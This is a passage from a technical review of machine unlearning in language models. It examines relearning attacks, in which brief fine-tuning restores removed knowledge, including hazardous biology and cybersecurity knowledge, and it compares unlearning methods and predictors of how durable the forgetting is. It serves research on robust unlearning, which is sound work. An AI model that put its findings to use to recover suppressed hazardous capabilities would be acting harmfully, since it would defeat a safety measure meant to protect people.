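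A joint study would also have to control for the fact that different weights can compute the same function. A transformer's attention layers use "query" and "key" vectors only through their products, so multiplying the query weights by a number and dividing the key weights by the same number doesn't change the outputs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues did this to BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, after unlearning had reduced its accuracy on a two-way classification task to about chance. The unlearned model needed 280 steps to recover, but only 25 when its query weights were multiplied by 32 and its key weights divided by 32.

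The rescaling changed the query weights by 31 times their own length, so it must have moved the model much further from the original. It probably also created a barrier, because halfway between the unscaled and rescaled versions, the query weights are 16.5 times their normal size and the key weights about 0.52 times, which makes their products about 8.5 times too large. Yet the rescaled model recovered 11 times as fast. This comparison comes from a single run, but in a model of 6.9 billion weights, rescaling in the opposite direction raised the median time to reach 60% training accuracy on hazardous biology from 125 steps to 225.

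## Language models: how few steps restore forgotten knowledge, and on what data

How much forgotten knowledge an unlearned language model regains depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, restored almost everything one model had forgotten by retraining it on about four of the forgotten questions. Retraining it on a thousand general instructions restored less than a tenth. Both runs started from the same weights, so the unlearned model's distance from the original cannot explain the difference.

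### Training on the forgotten subject

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, published recovery curves for three language models that had unlearned hazardous biology. One of them, Qwen3-8B, answered 64.8% of the test questions correctly before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered this to 38.9%, and 25 steps of fine-tuning on questions about the same subject raised it to 61.0%. Das and Roy also tested gradient difference and a method that edits activations, as well as their own method, LOCUS, which finds the parts of the network that contribute most to the hazardous answers and changes only those.

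The following table gives the share of the lost accuracy that Qwen3-8B regained, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Regained after 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52% | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 38% | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| Activation editing | 42.3% | 26% | 59% | 81% | 96% |
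| LOCUS | 37.8% | 9% | 25% | 50% | 76% |

Regaining half the lost accuracy took at most 10 steps after gradient ascent and about 50 after LOCUS. Regaining 80% took at most 25 steps after gradient ascent and more than 100 after LOCUS. The three methods other than LOCUS were almost level after 100 steps, so final accuracy alone would not show that recovery by step 10 was twice as large after gradient ascent as after activation editing. The smaller models behaved similarly. After 25 steps, Gemma-3-4B had regained 86% of the accuracy lost to gradient ascent and Phi-4-mini 82%, compared with 24% and 22% after LOCUS.

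The experiment has no control model that never had the knowledge, so some of each rise in accuracy could be new learning from the fine-tuning questions. In 25 steps on the same data, accuracy rose by 6.7 points for the model unlearned with LOCUS and by 22.1 points for the one unlearned with gradient ascent. Unless LOCUS also made the model slower to learn, new learning can explain at most 6.7 of those 22.1 points.

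Das and Roy also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from Qwen3-8B's activations. In the middle layers, they were still about 68% accurate after gradient ascent, compared with more than 76% in the original model. After LOCUS they reached only 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The fast recovery after gradient ascent therefore probably reflects old knowledge returning. The slower rise after LOCUS is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may have survived in a form a simple classifier cannot read, or the fine-tuning may have taught some of it again.

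Li and colleagues used TOFU's smallest standard forget set, which has 40 questions about two invented authors. They retrained each unlearned model on 10% of the questions and tested it on the rest. In a separate run, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on 1,000 instructions from Alpaca. They tried several learning rates and training lengths and reported the highest score, so their figures show how much knowledge can return but not how quickly. The forget score in the table measures word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100. The last column gives accuracy on a new task, sorting news articles by subject, after training on that task.

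| Qwen3-4B model | Forget score | After 10% of the forget set | After general instructions | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.16 | – | – | 87.89% |
| Gradient difference | 20.03 | 44.80 | 21.60 | 83.98% |
| RMU | 14.55 | 89.07 | 20.89 | 82.03% |
| NPO | 18.99 | 18.83 | 19.15 | 85.45% |

Some questions about the same two authors may contain hints to the answers of others, and this test also lacks a retrained model for comparison. But training on the same questions restored the RMU model and did not help the NPO model, so the questions alone cannot have supplied the answers. NPO had not made the model a poor learner in general, because the NPO model learned the news task better than the RMU model did.

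### General instructions and news articles

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found much more recovery after training on Alpaca. They trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model to forget 20 of TOFU's authors, then fine-tuned it on 200 Alpaca examples for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 43.6% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, from 1.1% to 22.2% with SalUn, which concentrates on the weights that most influence the forgotten answers, and from 3.7% to 11.3% with SCRUB.

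The original model's accuracy is not reported, but models on which unlearning had failed scored about 60%, so the gradient-ascent model probably regained around two thirds of what it had lost. Accuracy before fine-tuning predicted recovery poorly, since SalUn had the lowest score of the three and SCRUB the highest. General damage does not explain the differences in recovery either, because all three models scored between 52% and 54% on the retain set.

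Khan and Sohel write in their discussion that recovery through fine-tuning needs data relevant to the forgotten subject, but their own experiment contradicts this. Alpaca contains no facts about TOFU's fictional authors, so the model cannot have learned them from that data. But Khan and Sohel define their score only as accuracy on the forget set. If it gives credit for partly correct wording, some of the rise could come from more fluent answers.

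Li and colleagues found almost no recovery after training on the same collection of instructions. They also trained a Llama model of three billion weights on news articles for 891 steps after unlearning with gradient difference, and its forget score rose only from 19.32 to 22.18. The two teams used different models, methods and scores, and their forget sets differed tenfold in size. The results may also differ because unlearning damaged the rest of one model more than the other. If unrelated data restores memories by repairing such damage, it should restore less in a model with little damage. Khan and Sohel's gradient-ascent model scored 52% on the retain set, compared with 70% for a model that a failed unlearning method had left almost unchanged. The retain score of Li and colleagues' Qwen model fell only from 94 to 90 after gradient difference.

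On a second benchmark, of multiple-choice questions about real people, Li and colleagues' instructions raised the Llama model's accuracy after unlearning with gradient difference from 0% to 33.33%. Guessing would score above 0%, so the unlearned model was avoiding the right answers, and part of the rise could come from the model no longer avoiding them.

Khan and Sohel mainly study recovery without fine-tuning, by storing the weights at lower precision. In their simulation of 4-bit storage, the accuracy of a model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 2.8% to 26.2%. The simulation is doubtful because at 8 bits it gave a score of exactly zero for every method, including those that had failed to make the model forget. When they combined all the weights into one model and stored it with standard 4-bit software, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 1.4%.

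### Whether the topic matters

Early work on relearning from harmless text used material close to the forgotten topic. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After they fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, it reproduced the passage. BLUR, a later benchmark from an overlapping team, sorted fine-tuning texts into three levels of relevance. For questions about Harry Potter, these were descriptions of Harry, general text about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. More relevant text appeared to restore more of the forgotten knowledge.

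*Rethinking Benign Relearning* disputes this conclusion. BLUR trained for one pass through each text, so longer texts produced more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when training stopped. The researchers repeated the comparison with the same number of steps for every text (4 to 30, depending on the benchmark) at a learning rate of 0.00001, and recorded the highest score in each run. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared, and on the Harry Potter questions the filler restored about as much knowledge as the descriptions of Harry.

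The score measures word overlap with the original model's answers. Gradient ascent can leave a model producing gibberish, and any training that gets it to write ordinary sentences again could raise the overlap without restoring any facts. The similar scores may therefore mean that topic matters little for recovery, or that the measure mostly reflects repaired fluency.

### Sentence form against topic

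The researchers then tested whether similar sentences matter more than a shared topic. They made a LLaMA model of seven billion weights forget ten of TOFU's authors and checked whether it could still give each author's full name from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. They measured similarity between two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

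1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for questions about different authors and 0.23 for questions about the same authors.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning on the names of different authors brought back 20% of the forgotten names after 11 steps, 80% after 23, and 70% after both 35 and 47. Fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors themselves restored none at any of these points. An answer counted only if it contained the exact full name. A retrained model fine-tuned on both sets never produced any of the names, so the recovered names must have come from what unlearning had left in the weights.

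The two sets differ in the task they teach as well as in their wording, so the result does not isolate the effect of sentence form. The test asks for the name of a person described by facts, and only the set about different authors gave the model practice in producing a name from a description. Many of the questions about the forgotten authors included their names, and one question and answer even gave the named author's birthplace, but these questions ask for a fact about a named person.

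A second test, on Harry Potter, has a similar problem. The topical text, paragraphs that wholly or partly answered five of the ten test questions, had little effect. Questions and answers about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", had a strong effect and sometimes raised the score above its level before unlearning. Recovery alone cannot raise a score above the original, so some of the gain probably came from practice in answering questions.

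To rule out practice with the test format as the explanation, the researchers used questions to test a model on a biology text it had unlearned as running prose. They trained it on either nonsense prose that imitated the forgotten sentences or nonsense questions that imitated the test. The prose had a much stronger effect and almost fully restored performance after about 24 steps. This is good evidence that resemblance to the forgotten text matters more than resemblance to the test. However, the prose contained several of the original technical terms, so it was not completely free of the topic.

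The similarity measure is also too crude to explain the BLUR results. The average similarity to the Harry Potter questions was 0.19 for the descriptions of Harry and 0.18 for the Latin-like filler. The researchers use this closeness to explain why the two restored similar amounts of knowledge. But the filler has no English sentence structure, so a measure that rates it almost as highly as English prose can reveal little about sentence structure. The evidence from TOFU is stronger, because measures based on parts of speech and grammatical structure ranked its two sets in the same order.

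### The opening of the answer

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces the recovery of names to the standard phrases in TOFU's answers. An answer might begin "The full name of the author is" and end with the name. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the standard phrase than on the name, because the phrase recurs in nearly the same form across the forget set and every example raises its loss.

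They checked this by giving the unlearned model the opening of the answer and letting it supply the rest. Without any further fine-tuning, it gave the correct name about 90% of the time, even after unlearning had largely stopped it from answering the ordinary question. Training on other authors' names could restore the forgotten ones quickly because it only had to make the standard opening probable again.

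The same explanation fits models trained to refuse. When the researchers used refusal training instead of unlearning, the models stopped giving the names sooner than with gradient ascent or NPO, but recovered almost all of the names within a few steps of fine-tuning on other authors' names. Refusal training also changes the opening of an answer, and may leave the model's ability to give the name largely intact.

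The researchers propose paraphrasing the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. This reduced the similarity between those questions and the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrased questions, fine-tuning on other authors' names no longer restored any forgotten names. Giving the model the opening of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none after that, so the names themselves had become harder to produce.

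The paper's speed comparison between two fine-tuning methods is misleading because their learning rates differed fiftyfold. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, restored names faster than fine-tuning the whole network. The researchers attribute this to the small number of weights that LoRA updates. But they used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.000002 for the whole network, and that difference alone could produce a large gap in step counts.

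### Sentence form and the shared basin

The sentence-form explanation concerns which data move the weights toward recovery, while the shared-basin argument mainly concerns whether anything blocks that movement. The two are compatible, because how strongly the data move the weights toward recovery depends on how well the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the forget loss align. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* compares these gradients in the unlearned model and finds that the gradients for the forgotten name questions aligned much better with those for questions about other authors' names than with those for other questions about the forgotten authors. This was true after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB.

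Alignment leaves out the size of the gradient, which also affects relearning speed. Relearning here used only questions about other authors, which came from the retain set, and gradient ascent had badly damaged performance on that set. Word overlap with the correct retain-set answers was only 0.10 after ordinary unlearning, compared with 0.41 when the forget-set questions had been paraphrased. Fine-tuning therefore probably had a smaller error to correct in the paraphrased version. That version's resistance to relearning could come partly from the resulting smaller gradient, and not only from the loss of a shared sentence form. Comparing models with equal retain damage would help separate the two causes.

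The results do conflict with a stronger version of the shared-basin account, in which closeness to the original model is enough for fast relearning. The same unlearned model recovered 80% of the names in 23 steps on one dataset and none in 47 steps on another. A barrier could help explain this only if it appeared in the loss on one dataset and not the other, which the researchers did not measure. Predicting relearning speed therefore requires specifying the fine-tuning data as well as the position of the weights.

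### Collapsed models

Low recovery can also mean that unlearning has wrecked the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave eleven unlearned versions of a Llama model with eight billion weights the same short relearning run on hazardous knowledge. The results fell into three groups:

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
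|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | Three methods that had caused little forgetting | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working | RMU, a variant of RMU, NPO and two related methods | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

The almost unchanged models regained nothing because they had not lost the knowledge in the first place. The collapsed models scored at about the level of guessing on the forgotten subject, but they had also lost much of their ability to handle ordinary text. Their perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was roughly a hundred to a thousand times that of the original model. A ranking based only on recovery would put both groups ahead of the models that had forgotten something and could still handle ordinary text.

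Two unlearning methods that are both called gradient ascent gave very different results. Das and Roy's version raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.42 to 14.85, and 25 steps of relearning restored most of the lost accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou's version raised perplexity about a thousandfold, and relearning restored almost nothing. Repairing mild damage can help restore the forgotten knowledge, but severe damage may take longer to repair than a short test allows.

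The model unlearned with Khan and Sohel's own method probably belongs with the collapsed ones. Before fine-tuning, it scored only 4.5% on the retain set, so it had lost nearly everything it was supposed to keep. Its forget-set accuracy then fell from 4.0% to zero during fine-tuning on general instructions, which Khan and Sohel present as added robustness.

A longer run could produce the opposite error. As a collapsed model regains the ability to read a question and choose an answer, its forget score may rise even if few of the forgotten facts survive. Tracking the retain score during relearning would help detect this, because a forget score that rises only in step with the retain score may reflect general repair. This check would not be conclusive, since general repair can also make surviving facts accessible again. Another check is to inspect the network's activations. *Unlearning Isn't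 Deletion*, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that Ataee and Triantafillou cite, examined at that level whether unlearning can be reversed.

### Models that no longer learn

A model can also relearn slowly because it has become slow to learn anything. Li and colleagues point out that defences against relearning can reduce a model's ability to learn new tasks, which they call plasticity. TAR, for example, checks during its training that general abilities survive, but only on the model before the simulated attack. A model that hardly responds to any training could pass that check and appear resistant to relearning.

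They trained two defended versions of a Llama model unlearned with gradient difference. Both defences applied a simulated relearning update, penalised forgotten answers that returned, and kept the model's predictions on retain data close to those of a reference model. In the first version, the reference was the unlearned model before the update. This penalised every change the update made to those predictions, including useful ones. In the second version, which they call update-matched unlearning, the reference received the same update, so the penalty on prediction changes covered only those the defence had added.

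They then trained all three models on news classification for 891 steps. The original model, before any unlearning, reached 86.72% on this task.

| Model | Rise in forget score | Accuracy on news classification |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, no defence | 2.86 | 82.03% |
| Defence with the unchanged reference | 0.32 | 78.91% |
| Defence with the updated reference | 0.88 | 85.16% |

The model that recovered least was also the worst at learning the new task. All three had started within one point of each other on news classification, so the differences arose during training. With three times the weight on the term that pulls the model toward the reference, the two defended models had forget scores of only 9.74 and 11.32 after retraining on 10% of the forget set. But the gap between them on the news task widened. The model with the unchanged reference reached 74.36%, compared with 84.62%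 for the one with the updated reference.

Tests of relearning speed therefore need a second control besides the retrained model. Timing how fast each unlearned model learns a task it has never seen would show whether it is slow only at recovering the forgotten material. NPO's resistance on TOFU looks specific to the forgotten material, because its models learned news classification better than those produced by gradient difference or RMU. The case is weaker for facts about real people, where NPO lowered the Llama model's score from 89.22 to 56.25 on knowledge it should have kept, so its low recovery may partly reflect damage to the model.

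## What predicts relearning better than distance

Unlearned language models recover forgotten knowledge at very different rates, even after fine-tuning on the same data. In image classifiers, distance from the original model was the most promising predictor of such differences. For language models, researchers have proposed several other predictors: which weights changed, how flat the loss is around the unlearned model, which parts of the activations changed, and how improbable the forgotten answers became.

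### How far unlearning moves a language model

Most unlearning methods barely move the weights. *QUAIL* (2026) gives two reasons. Unlearning typically uses learning rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, compared with about 10⁻⁴ in ordinary training. It also often penalises changes in behaviour on the retain set, with a weight 2 to 300 times that of the forgetting term.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues measured both distance and recovery. The table below gives their averages for a LLaMA model of about 1.2 billion weights on TOFU. Recovery is the rise in extraction strength after one epoch of fine-tuning, averaged over runs that used retain data, the forget set or both. Forget-retain pruning (FRP) is their method. They propose the alignment gap as an alternative to distance, and its values are multiplied by 100 here.

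| Model | Distance from original | Alignment gap | Usefulness before relearning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | about 3 | – | 0.596 | 0.008 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.193 |
| Gradient difference | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.498 | 0.198 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.487 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.561 | 0.420 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.079 |
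| FRP | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.384 | 0.029 |
| FRP, sparing more retain weights | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.494 | 0.058 |

NPO and RMU moved the model almost equally far, but RMU's model recovered more than three times as much. The retrained model was only about a fortieth as far from the original as the selectively pruned model, yet it recovered almost nothing, so resistance to relearning does not require a large distance.

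Within a single method, recovery can even increase with distance. As the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of TOFU, NPO's distance rose from 0.353 to 1.065, and its recovery after fine-tuning on both kinds of data rose from 0.079 to 0.300. The larger forget sets required more change to the weights and also left more to recover.

Distance does separate the pruned models from those produced by gradient-based methods, and the pruned models resist relearning better. Lee and colleagues also found that distilling an unlearned model into a randomly initialised student made relearning much slower, although the student's distance from the original partly reflects its random starting weights. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes REPO, a method that makes language models less toxic and changes the weights more than NPO does. Fine-tuning a GPT-2 model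 on toxic text raised its toxicity score from 0.206 to 0.294 after REPO, and from 0.230 to 0.377 after NPO. But REPO also concentrates its effect on toxic words, so its advantage could come from the location of the changes rather than their size.

An appendix by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also compares loss barriers, but it measures recovery after a fixed relearning run, not by the number of steps recovery takes. They found no barrier between the original model and any of the 42 models produced by gradient difference, NPO, RMU and FRP. Only selective pruning produced barriers. FRP's models resist relearning even though they also have no barrier, so the lack of a barrier cannot explain why RMU's models recover quickly.

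### Which weights moved

Retain-only fine-tuning provides no gradient for a weight whose input is zero on all the retain data. From this, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that an edit lasts if it changes weights that matter for the forgotten material but are hardly used on the retain data, although the model could still relearn the answer through other weights.

Inputs are seldom completely silent, so the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) uses ratios. It first gives each weight two importance scores:

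Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼᶠ / (xⱼʳ + ε)

Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼʳ / (xⱼᶠ + ε)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the original weight from input j to output i of a layer, xⱼᶠ and xⱼʳ are the typical sizes of the input's activation on forget and retain text, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 2 on forget text and 0.1 on retain text scores F = 10 and R = 0.025. If the input is equally active on both, F and R are both 0.5. With D as the list of squared weight changes,

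FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. A high value means that unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more for the forget set.

The subtraction prevents random damage from scoring well. When the researchers added noise to Qwen2.5-14B, the first term alone was 0.38, higher than FRP's 0.22. After the subtraction, the noise scored 0.0039 and FRP scored 0.092.

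They then compared distance and FRAG as predictors across 30 unlearned models, covering five methods, three forget-set sizes and two model sizes. They left out collapsed models. The table shows rank correlations with recovery after fine-tuning on both forget and retain data. A good predictor of resistance should have a correlation near −1.

| Models compared | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
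| The 24 not made with FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| The 15 smaller models | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| The 15 larger models | −0.17 | −0.72 |

The FRAG correlations are hard to reconcile with the paper's scores for individual models. For the 24 models not made with FRP, the listed distances reproduce the reported correlation of −0.10, but the listed FRAG scores give about −0.27 instead of the reported −0.74. Rounding leaves many of those scores tied, but no way of breaking the ties makes the correlation stronger than −0.4. The reported correlations may come from a different version of the scores.

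FRAG also fails on the comparison between RMU and NPO, which is the clearest evidence against distance as a predictor. It gives RMU a slightly higher score, which wrongly predicts that RMU's model would resist relearning better. The researchers acknowledge that FRAG distinguishes poorly among methods that make small changes to many weights. It is good at separating those methods from pruning, but distance can also do that.

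Comparing the two pruning methods gives better evidence for the underlying idea. The version of FRP that spares more retain weights left the model about as useful as selective pruning did (0.494 against 0.486). This version moved the weights only two thirds as far as selective pruning, yet the model recovered less. Choosing the right weights can therefore make up for a shorter distance. This is consistent with the slow recovery that Das and Roy found after LOCUS, which also changes only selected parts of the network.

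FRAG cannot replace distance entirely, because cosine similarity ignores the size of a change. A tiny edit to well-chosen weights would score as high as a large one, though it might not make the model forget anything. When the share of weights that FRP removed rose from 0.5% to 10%, distance rose from 61 to 178 and recovery on retain data fell from 0.055 to 0.026. FRAG rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 (again multiplied by 100). Usefulness also fell from 0.544 to 0.143, so some of the resistance to relearning was probably due to general damage to the model.

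Distance may matter most when the fine-tuning data include the forget set. Such data activate the previously silent inputs, so the gradient argument no longer protects the edit, yet FRP's models still resisted best. Adam's limit on step length may explain this, since a short run cannot undo the pruning. A longer run did bring most of the knowledge back:

| Extraction strength | Before | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
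|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| FRP | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |

FRP recovered only slightly more slowly than NPO, although it moved the weights more than a hundred times as far in the main experiment. FRP started with a lower usefulness score, 0.405 compared with 0.568 for NPO.

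Researchers could test the effect of an edit's location separately from its length by comparing edits that are equally long and cause equal forgetting and equal damage to other capabilities. Some edits would change weights whose inputs are close to zero on retain data, and others would change weights whose inputs are active. If location is decisive, the first group should last much longer when the model is retrained only on retain data. That advantage should shrink when the retraining data includes the forget set.

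### Flatness around the unlearned model

Another approach is to measure how quickly the unwanted behaviour returns as the weights move away from the unlearned model. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, define the "relearn margin" as the smallest weight change that restores the behaviour. This is also a distance, but it is measured from the unlearned model to the nearest model that has recovered the behaviour, which need not be the original.

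Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, try to increase this margin with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flat regions of a loss. Let ℓ_f be an unlearning loss that is low when the model has forgotten, ℓ_r the retain loss and μ a constant. They minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + μ·ℓ_r(θ),

so that the model stays forgetful even after the most damaging weight change δ of length ρ. To first order, the worst change follows the gradient, and the first term becomes

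ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖.

Training therefore penalises a steep slope, which would let relearning restore the knowledge with a small movement. This also reduces curvature along the gradient.

They tested the method on Zephyr-7B, after unlearning had reduced its accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 26%. They fine-tuned it on a few examples from the forget set.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy after NPO | Accuracy after sharpness-aware NPO |
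|---|---|---|
| 20 examples, 1 epoch | 43% | 30% |
| 40 examples, 1 epoch | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, 1 epoch | 63% | 55% |
| 20 examples, 3 epochs | 63% | 41% |

The advantage also appeared after fine-tuning on unrelated news, mathematics problems and film reviews. Averaging the weights from several points in training also helped, similar to what Cheng and Amiri found when they averaged models along a path. Both versions of NPO left general knowledge at similar levels, 44% and 42%, so extra damage is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

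Sharpness-aware training explicitly protected the model only within a radius ρ of 0.01. In a model of seven billion weights, one Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00001 can cover up to 0.84, more than 80 times that radius. Relearning can therefore leave the protected region in a single step, so any lasting benefit must come from flatness that extends well beyond it. Fan and colleagues plot a smoother loss around the sharpness-aware models, but they plot it along random directions, which can miss the steep direction that relearning follows.

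Other experiments give mixed results. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 20 forgotten TOFU examples and measured word overlap with the correct answers to other forgotten questions. The overlap was 0.414 after sharpness-aware NPO and 0.348 after ordinary NPO. However, the sharpness-aware model had forgotten much less to begin with, so the comparison does not measure resistance to relearning alone. Yan and colleagues report that sharpness-aware NPO eventually reduced a model's usefulness almost to zero on the Harry Potter benchmark.

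A flat loss can also have causes unrelated to resistance. A collapsed model may have a flat forget loss because small weight changes leave it equally bad at everything, so flatness is useful as a predictor only among models that still work. In image classifiers, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that unlearning sometimes made the loss flatter even without sharpness-aware training.

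Flatness could explain why models at the same distance from the original relearn at different speeds, because it affects how far an unlearned model must move to recover. To test this, researchers could train NPO models with different values of ρ until they match in distance, forget score and usefulness. They would then measure the slope and curvature along the direction each model moves during relearning, and check whether these predict how many steps relearning takes.

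### Which components of the activations changed

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) divide a model's activations on the forget set into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Changes to the minor components are much more likely to last.

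Using a linear approximation, they estimate the recovered share of the change along component k after T steps as

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a positive constant. If cσₖ² is 0.2 for a dominant component and 0.002 for a minor one, 20 steps reverse 98% of the change in the first case and 4% in the second.

This is the exponential decay of the quadratic model, with variance in the role of curvature. In a related calculation for a linear layer, the researchers approximate the curvature along a direction in the weights by

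λᵢⱼ = αᵢβⱼ,

where αᵢ measures how strongly the relearning data activate one input direction and βⱼ how strongly the loss responds to one output direction. A silent input has αᵢ = 0, so the curvature is zero and the edit survives. The silent weights that FRAG looks for are thus an extreme case of the same mechanism.

Weight-space distance should predict relearning better when all unlearning methods spread their changes over directions in the same proportions. In the quadratic model, how much displacement remains after relearning depends on how much of it lies in directions of low curvature, so with equal proportions a longer displacement would leave more behind. Random noise in image classifiers may come close to meeting this condition, but gradient-based unlearning tends to change weights in directions that relearning can reverse.

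*RepSelect* (2026) supports the claim that unlearning and relearning use the same directions. It analysed 400 forget-set components and measured how much of each weight update lay in the 50 most dominant ones. In two language models, the share was 25% to 84% for four common unlearning methods and 10% to 12% for the paper's own method, which avoids those components. Relearning updates were also concentrated in the top 50.

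Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which steered the changes into the minor components. They applied this to a method that disrupts the outputs of a network's internal layers. They combined that method with the filter from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, which removes common directions from each weight update. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 80% of the forget set for up to 100 epochs, and tested it on the rest.

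| Forget set | Accuracy before unlearning | After relearning: filter only | Filter and sharpness-aware training | Filter and minor components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 37.2% | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 29.7% | 31.4% | 26.4% |
| Years of historical events | 68.4% | 39.4% | 36.9% | 30.9% |

Targeting minor components helped on all three forget sets, while sharpness-aware training did better on cybersecurity but made biology slightly worse. Without the filter, sharpness-aware training did not help NPO on cybersecurity, where accuracy was 57.7% with it and 57.1% without it. Relearning lasted much longer than in Fan and colleagues' experiment, so flatness may have only delayed recovery in their experiment.

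Removing dominant components also worked better than removing the same number of random ones, which led to accuracies of 37.6% on cybersecurity and 29.7% on biology. But the models had forgotten different amounts before relearning. In a fairer comparison on cybersecurity, both models started at about 24% accuracy. Relearning raised accuracy to 32.6% in the model whose unlearning targeted minor components and to 38.9% in the other.

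Even this comparison doesn't rule out distance as the explanation. Reaching the same level of forgetting took 208 unlearning steps with minor components and 96 without, so the more resistant model may also have moved further in weight space. Xiao and colleagues do not report distances. Repeating the comparison at equal distances would show whether the choice of components has its own effect.

### How improbable the forgotten answer became

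A model that has just stopped giving an answer and one that considers it almost impossible can produce the same wrong output. Yin and colleagues measure this difference with the answer margin,

m = log p(correct token) − log p(most probable other token).

If the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is about −0.4. If they are 0.0001 and 0.9, it is −9.1. The model gives a wrong token in both cases, but relearning has to change the probabilities much more in the second. Yin and colleagues measure the margin at the point in each answer where the model is most uncertain and subtract the retrained model's average margin. They call the difference the cliff gap.

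In tests of 14 unlearning methods on language models of three sizes, 41 of the 42 resulting models still favoured the forgotten answers more than a retrained model did. The exception had lost its general abilities. One cause of the remaining preference is that losses such as NPO barely lower an answer's probability once it is already improbable, while training on similar retain questions raises it again.

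The gap's rank correlation with recovery was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.78 from the smallest to the largest model size. These correlations are about as strong as the published ones for FRAG, but they may partly reflect differences in initial forgetting. Recovery in the main experiments is the score after fine-tuning, so a model that has forgotten little will score high even if fine-tuning adds nothing. A stricter test would be to predict how many steps relearning takes among models with equal starting scores.

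Yin and colleagues also prove a limit on how much fine-tuning can raise the gap. For N steps with total length s, it is at most

gap after relearning ≤ gap before + G·s + L·s²/(2N) + c,

where G is the steepest slope of a smoothed version of the margin within the region that fine-tuning can reach, L bounds its curvature, and c is a small smoothing error. A model with a very negative gap therefore has to move further before its answers recover. The relevant distance is again the one from the unlearned model, and the original weights don't appear in the formula. In measured attacks, the bound was too loose by a factor of ten to a hundred, so it cannot give useful step counts.

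To lower the margin, they add a loss that keeps penalizing an answer after it has become improbable. On the smallest model, this reduced the average score after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, but it also reduced usefulness from 0.27 to 0.11. The RMU model scored only 0.029 after relearning, but its usefulness was zero, so it had collapsed.

Luo and colleagues provide separate evidence that the depth of suppression matters, since relearning slowed in their small networks before the internal representations had decayed. But deeper forgetting in the outputs does not always last longer. In Chen, Hsieh and colleagues' experiment with the largest forget set, RMU and FRP reduced extraction strength to similar levels, 0.056 and 0.062. After fine-tuning on forget and retain data, extraction strength rose by 0.644 for RMU and only 0.059 for FRP. Measuring the two models' margins would help show whether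 this difference comes from the depth of suppression or the location of the changes. Depth could explain RMU's faster recovery if its margin is much higher, but location is the better explanation if the margins are equal.

### Whether the answer is still readable inside the model

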